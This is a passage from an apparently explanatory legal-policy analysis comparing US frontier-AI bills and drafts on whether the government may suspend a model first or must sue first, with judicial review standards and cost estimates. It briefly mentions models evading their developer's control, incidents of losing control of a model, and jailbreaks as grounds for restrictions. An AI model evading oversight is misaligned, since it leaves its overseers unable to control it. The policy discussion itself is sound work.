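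A pending penalty would also keep the case from becoming moot, since the developer would owe money only if the order was valid. The bill doesn't let a defendant challenge a final order in the penalty case itself, so the developer would have to continue its separate suit. If the Secretary rescinded an order shortly before an expected defeat, the developer could argue that the government had stopped voluntarily and might start again. That argument would be weaker if the order had expired at its 90-day limit.

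### Should Congress bar early review?

The best argument for making developers wait is that a court could accomplish little in the first few weeks. The department would still be gathering evidence, and the judge would have to choose between the government's incomplete evidence and a developer's assurances, much as Judge Harvey did in the 2,4,5-T case. A wrong decision to restore a model could be irreversible, especially if criminals used it before an appeal. After a hearing, the judge would have a fuller record and a reasoned decision to review.

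A single challenge to a final order would also avoid parallel proceedings like those that slowed Anthropic's supply-chain case, and a 45-day wait is short for federal litigation.

Those 45 days may be the most expensive part of the dispute for a developer, though, because customers can switch to a rival within hours and some will not return. The department could have acted without notice, a technical assessment or a full finding, and the same Secretary would then decide whether the evidence was adequate. Officials would also have less reason to prepare a careful case than they do under the pesticide statute, because no judge could review it during that time.

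The 45-day bar on access to a judge would be harder to defend if a court decided that an order targeted the content of a model's answers, because free-speech law under *Freedman* would then require a prompt ruling. The exception for constitutional claims might let a developer raise this argument immediately.

The bar seems reasonable when the department has given real notice and listened to the developer before acting. It is much harder to justify when the Secretary has done neither, because nobody outside the department would have tested the evidence. Congress could let a judge review those orders within days. Without having to evaluate a virology test, the judge could at least check that the model was covered and that the Secretary had a genuine reason for not giving notice.

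### Restrictions under other laws

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. If officials imposed one anyway, it would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the DC district court to declare it unlawful or block it.

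The developer could sue immediately over an improper export restriction, without waiting for a final order under section 8, but it could not immediately challenge a provisional order that the Secretary had issued under the bill. The suit would also fill the main gap in the June dispute, because a developer would no longer depend on the APA. The judge would decide independently whether another law authorized the restriction.

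Whether the clause applies depends heavily on the government's reason for acting. In June, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, while Sacks cited the jailbreak. If Sacks's account was a substantial part of the real reason, and the feared harm was large and imminent enough, the clause would have barred the export order. If Lutnick's account was complete, the order might have survived. An official who wanted to avoid section 8 could cite espionage or a smaller danger, and the developer would need evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Only the targeted developer can bring this suit, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech could not.

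The suit might also reach informal pressure, because it covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model and the clause does not expressly require final agency action. OpenAI could have tried to bring such a suit when officials asked for a limited launch of GPT-5.6. The government would answer that a voluntary request leaves nothing to enforce, and OpenAI would still have had to prove what officials feared.

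The White House's unpublished August framework raises the same difficulty. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats the framework as a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A developer that held a model back under the framework might be able to sue, but only if it could show that the government imposed the condition because of an imminent catastrophe. The clause would not stop officials from running a voluntary programme for other reasons.

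### The faster route for data centres

The *Protect American AI Act of 2026* (PROTECTAI), a House Judiciary Committee discussion draft from March 2026, would send a different kind of AI dispute straight to the appeals courts: challenges to federal permits for data centres and the infrastructure that supports them. The appeals court for the area where the project is located would have exclusive jurisdiction, and would have to docket the case as soon as practicable and expedite it. Opponents would have 90 days from publication of a final permit to sue.

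Direct review suits permit disputes better than it would suit disputes over model tests. Courts usually decide permit cases on a written environmental record. If the parties disagree about how a model test was run, a trial judge can hear experts more easily than an appeals court can.

Both measures would leave the government's decision in force during the case, so a data-centre builder could keep using its permit while its neighbours sued, but an AI developer would have to keep its model suspended. A judge could end an unlawful suspension under the FRONTIER Act, but the data-centre draft would not let a judge cancel a permit even after finding that the environmental review broke the law. The judge could only send the matter back to the agency, which would continue to process the applications.

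Neither measure sets a deadline for judgment. A slow court is mostly a nuisance for a builder with a valid permit, but it lengthens the suspension for an AI developer.

### Criticism and prospects

Published criticism of the FRONTIER Act has focused mostly on when the government could act, and much less on how a court would review its actions. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that developers would have to report incidents such as losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed, but the government could act only on very large dangers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also called for changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,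 but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for relying on private specialists and letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Lowering that threshold would make judicial review more important, because officials would restrict more models on weaker evidence of harm.

Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Act creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. This official would write the rules and license the verification firms. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but could ignore the advice. Without experienced staff in that office, the department would have a weaker claim to judicial deference.

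In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, sought a September committee vote and new language on containing models during testing. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked his proposal to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the bill could join a package ready for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed three sponsors from each party and showed the bill pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

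The text may soon change. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These changes respond to some of the criticism. Officials could use the new correction power well before a catastrophe was imminent, so developers would need to know whether they could challenge an order immediately. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

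If the current Congress does not pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Fifty-six is four short of the votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but considers their timing uncertain under divided government.

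## Who must go to court first: rival bills and drafts

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model and leave the developer to sue afterwards. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge of the DC district court to suspend a model, instead of doing so itself. Four months earlier, the department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline by letter.

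### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to do over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control, according to Business Today. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but a longer list of causes, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If these accounts of Anthropic's draft are complete, the government could not block a model for helping people make nerve gas.

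Independent evaluators registered with the department would supply much of the evidence by periodically assessing each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Press accounts differ on what would happen next. CNA says the Commerce Department could choose whether to sue, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes the lawsuit as a duty. The difference matters because the draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model. If Commerce has a choice and does nothing, no other federal agency could act on the evaluator's warning by halting the model. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally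 can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so nobody outside the department could easily force it to sue.

It is also unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June export controls. Commerce could argue that a licence requirement for foreign users doesn't suspend a model, since the developer may still serve Americans. Anthropic would reply that the requirement took its models offline everywhere. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by covering any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, and a court-first bill would need similar wording.

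The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would be among the companies the bill regulates. The June framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has already lost a model to a letter that arrived on a Friday evening, and it has an obvious interest in preventing a repeat. That interest is a reason to read the draft sceptically, though the same procedure would protect Anthropic's competitors, and a company with this experience may understand the problem better than most.

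Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that included independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If officials could block a release over a failed test, without waiting for an imminent catastrophe, they would have much more power than under the October draft. Amodei may still want a judge to approve each decision to block a model.

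### What changes when the government is the plaintiff

The most visible change is that the model stays available until a judge acts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an extreme emergency can do so before hearing from the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A private company that obtains one normally has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal government doesn't. Unless Congress provided otherwise, Commerce could presumably use this procedure under Anthropic's draft.

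Judges have acted quickly for the government before. In the hydrogen bomb case, the judge issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after first barring publication of the article, even though the government sought a prior restraint.

In a court-first system, the government would also carry the burden of proof. Under the APA, a developer has to show that officials acted unreasonably, and it needs a stay to get its model back while the case is pending. If the department had to go to court first, it would have to meet the tests for interim relief that usually defeat private companies. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) that these tests apply to federal agencies too. The National Labor Relations Board had asked a judge to make Starbucks rehire workers it had dismissed during a union campaign. Some lower courts granted such requests if the board had reasonable cause to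 believe an employer had broken the law. The Supreme Court required the ordinary test, including a clear showing that the board was likely to win, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

At trial, the department would normally have to prove that its account was more likely than not to be true. For a low-probability catastrophe, it would have to prove that a sufficient risk existed, not that the disaster would probably happen, so a 5% chance of an epidemic might well be enough. Congress should specify how likely the harm must be, or judges will have to choose a figure.

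If the government were the plaintiff, the judge would also decide the facts instead of checking the agency's reasoning about them. In the earlier example of a model that broke into a simulated company network with its safeguards off, a court reviewing the agency's order would ask whether officials had adequately explained why that test mattered. In a suit brought by the government, its testers could face cross-examination, the developer could call its own engineers, and the judge could appoint an expert to repeat the test with the safeguards on. *Baltimore Gas*, which protects an agency's scientific predictions from close review, would have much less force because there would not yet be an agency decision to review. A judge with no training in computer security might still trust government scientists more than a company's employees.

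Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Whichever side won the first hearing, the developer or the government, would therefore have a strong position on appeal.

Requiring the government to go to court first would make it harder for it to use secret evidence. In Anthropic's supply-chain case, the statute let judges uphold an order using classified material that the company couldn't see. But a plaintiff normally has to show its evidence to the defendant. If the National Security Agency tested a model and refused to release the results, Commerce might have to drop the case or rely on weaker public evidence. A court-first statute would therefore need a procedure for classified tests, such as giving the developer's cleared lawyers access to the results.

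Requiring the government to sue does not guarantee any of this. Congress could make the department go to court first and still tell the judge to accept its findings if substantial evidence supported them. The developer would then get a hearing before it lost its model, but the judge would defer to the department much as judges do under the APA. A comparison of bills therefore has to cover the standard of review as well as who sues.

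### The imminent-hazard lawsuit

Congress has already used the court-first design for consumer goods. Under section 2061 of Title 15, when a product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury", the Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer, or ask the court to seize the product. The judge can grant temporary or permanent relief, including a recall, a public warning or refunds. The commission can sue even if its own proceeding against the product is under way.

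The commission has seldom used this power. Its best-known case concerned all-terrain vehicles, small off-road vehicles linked to hundreds of deaths, many of them among children. The government sued five distributors in the DC district court on 30 December 1987. The companies had already agreed to an interim settlement, under which they stopped selling three-wheeled models. The judge approved the final version on 28 April 1988, 120 days after the suit began. The companies also agreed to offer safety training but did not have to refund existing owners.

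No judge decided whether the vehicles were imminently hazardous, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a court would settle a technical dispute. It better illustrates how slowly officials can prepare a lawsuit, since the Justice Department filed the case about a year after the commission voted to bring it, and the vehicles stayed on sale in the meantime. An AI bill could reduce this delay by letting Commerce use its own lawyers.

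A contested case can take longer. In 1977 the commission sued makers of aluminium house wiring, which it considered a fire risk, and in 1979 the DC Circuit was still considering whether the wiring counted as a consumer product. With an AI model, the parties might dispute whether the model met the bill's legal threshold, or whether a cyberattack by its users counted as a danger "from" the model. A restraining order could protect the public during such disputes, but only if the government convinced the judge that it would probably win them.

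### The Senate negotiations

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) spent September negotiating a bill that would let the government act first. According to Stan, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the senators were also considering making developers demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions.

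A right to challenge a decision in federal court adds little by itself, because the APA would usually provide one anyway. The bill would add more if it specified which court hears the case, how soon that court must rule, and whether the block stays in force until then. If it specified none of these, the APA's default rules would apply.

The senators also disagreed about who should test the models. If government scientists ran the tests, a judge in a later lawsuit would have good reason to defer to their predictions. If a private evaluator ran them and officials simply adopted its conclusion, the developer could argue that the agency had used no expertise of its own.

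*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could consider a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress. The senators do not appear to have published a text since, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control in January.

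### What the other bills provide

Several other bills would give officials some power over a model's release. Few of them deal with the courts in any detail.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Who would probably sue first |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | A Commerce official prohibits its deployment | Developer |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The law bars deployment by a developer that doesn't take part in federal testing | Government, for penalties |
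| Warner's bill (July 2026) | Fines for late access, which the developer can avoid by withdrawing the model | Government, for fines |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security orders the developer to shut it down or slow it | Developer |

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* came closest to a licensing system. Republican Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill would have required developers to run a government-designed evaluation before deploying a frontier model and send the results to a new under secretary of commerce. The under secretary could have prohibited deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security.

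The under secretary would have had 90 days to review a model and would have had to explain any prohibition. The developer could then request a second review of up to 90 days and ask the Secretary of Commerce to reconsider, which could take another 90. A developer that used all three stages might wait 270 days for the department's final answer.

The section creating this process doesn't mention a court, so the APA default would apply. The developer could probably sue straight after the first prohibition, because the APA doesn't require a company to use an optional internal appeal. Under the bill, the under secretary would have had to judge the results against standard criteria and a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without a frontier model. A developer could object that officials had ignored the baseline, for example by counting help that anyone could find in a textbook. But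 a court would defer to officials on whether the developer's safeguards were "sufficient", because that would be mostly a technical judgement.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. A company that didn't comply could not deploy its model and would risk a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated could therefore deploy a model that had failed every test.

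Disputes under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be about cooperation. If the department accused a developer of withholding training data the department needed, the developer could release the model and defend itself when the government sued for penalties. Few companies would risk penalties of $1 million a day. It would be safer to ask a court to rule on the demand before releasing the model. The developer would sue under the APA because the bill has no review procedure of its own.

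Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that developers would not need approval to release the model and would not have to fix any problems the agency found. The law firm adds that the bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements over test results. Such a procedure would be less necessary than under a licensing law, because a bad result would not block the release.

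To comply with the bill, a developer that released a model without giving the required access would still have to withdraw it temporarily and let the agency test it. The Attorney General would have to allow the developer seven days to comply before taking enforcement action. The bill covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition is vague, so a developer might reasonably believe that its model fell outside it and learn otherwise only after release.

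That developer could ignore the notice and dispute the definition when the government sued. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day would total $4.5 million over 45 days, compared with up to $450 million under the FRONTIER Act, so a large company might well choose to fight. The developer could also try suing first. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an order to restore wetlands on their land before the agency enforced it, partly because their potential penalties were growing every day. The government would answer that the Attorney General's notice is only a warning.

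The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials the most direct power. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order leading developers to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Consultation might help the department defend its prediction of danger in court, especially if those officials had tested the model. Unless the bill names another route, a developer would have to comply and then sue under the APA. A slowdown would be harder to challenge than a shutdown, because the developer could not easily show irreparable injury while its customers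 still had some access.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. If Congress did not settle those points, courts would have to decide some of them, probably with very little time.

In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text and could adopt either design. Trahan may also advance a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, according to Lau and colleagues. On 4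 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

### The cost of each mistake

If the government must sue first, the worst mistake is leaving a dangerous model running while officials prepare a case and a judge considers it. If the government can act first, the worst mistake is blocking a safe model for weeks. A rough calculation with invented numbers helps compare the two mistakes.

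Suppose a model has an even chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each day it is online. A judge would need three days to decide correctly. If officials could act before a judge ruled, a wrongful suspension would last 45 days, the maximum for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and cost the developer and its customers $10 million a day.

- Waiting for the judge has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1% × 3, or 1.5% of the damage a disaster would cause.
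- Suspending first has an expected cost of 0.5 × 45 × $10 million, or $225 million.

The two costs are equal if a disaster would cause $15 billion in damage. For a $1 billion cyberattack, roughly the minimum in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, waiting for the judge would be better. For an epidemic, suspending first would be much better. But if a judge reviewed the suspension within five days instead of 45, a mistaken suspension would cost only $25 million on average, and suspending first would be better for any disaster that would cause more than about $1.7 billion in damage.

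The numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and many people would object to putting a price on deaths at all. Blocking a model can also endanger the public, because security teams use the same models to find and fix flaws. Still, the calculation shows that the delay before a judge sees the evidence can matter as much as who sues.

It also assumes that officials would bring the same cases under both systems, which is unlikely. An agency that can act by letter risks little if it is wrong, since the developer gets no damages, so it will probably suspend more safe models. If it had to persuade a judge, it would risk a public defeat and might hesitate or spend months collecting evidence, as happened with all-terrain vehicles. A lawsuit could also alert criminals to a jailbreak before anyone had fixed it. The government could file its evidence under seal, but the suit itself might prompt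 people to look for the jailbreak.

California officials have proposed combining the two designs. A state report published on 16 November recommends letting officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The proposal needs legislation to take effect, and a federal law might override it.

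Congress could make such a system fairer by requiring the government to file its evidence in court on the day it suspends a model, and by ending the suspension after a few days unless a judge extends it. The public would be protected immediately, and the developer would not have to prove its model safe to end the suspension. The main danger is that a judge who has only a few days and fears causing a disaster will extend almost every suspension. Even then, the government would have to produce evidence that Anthropic never saw in June.
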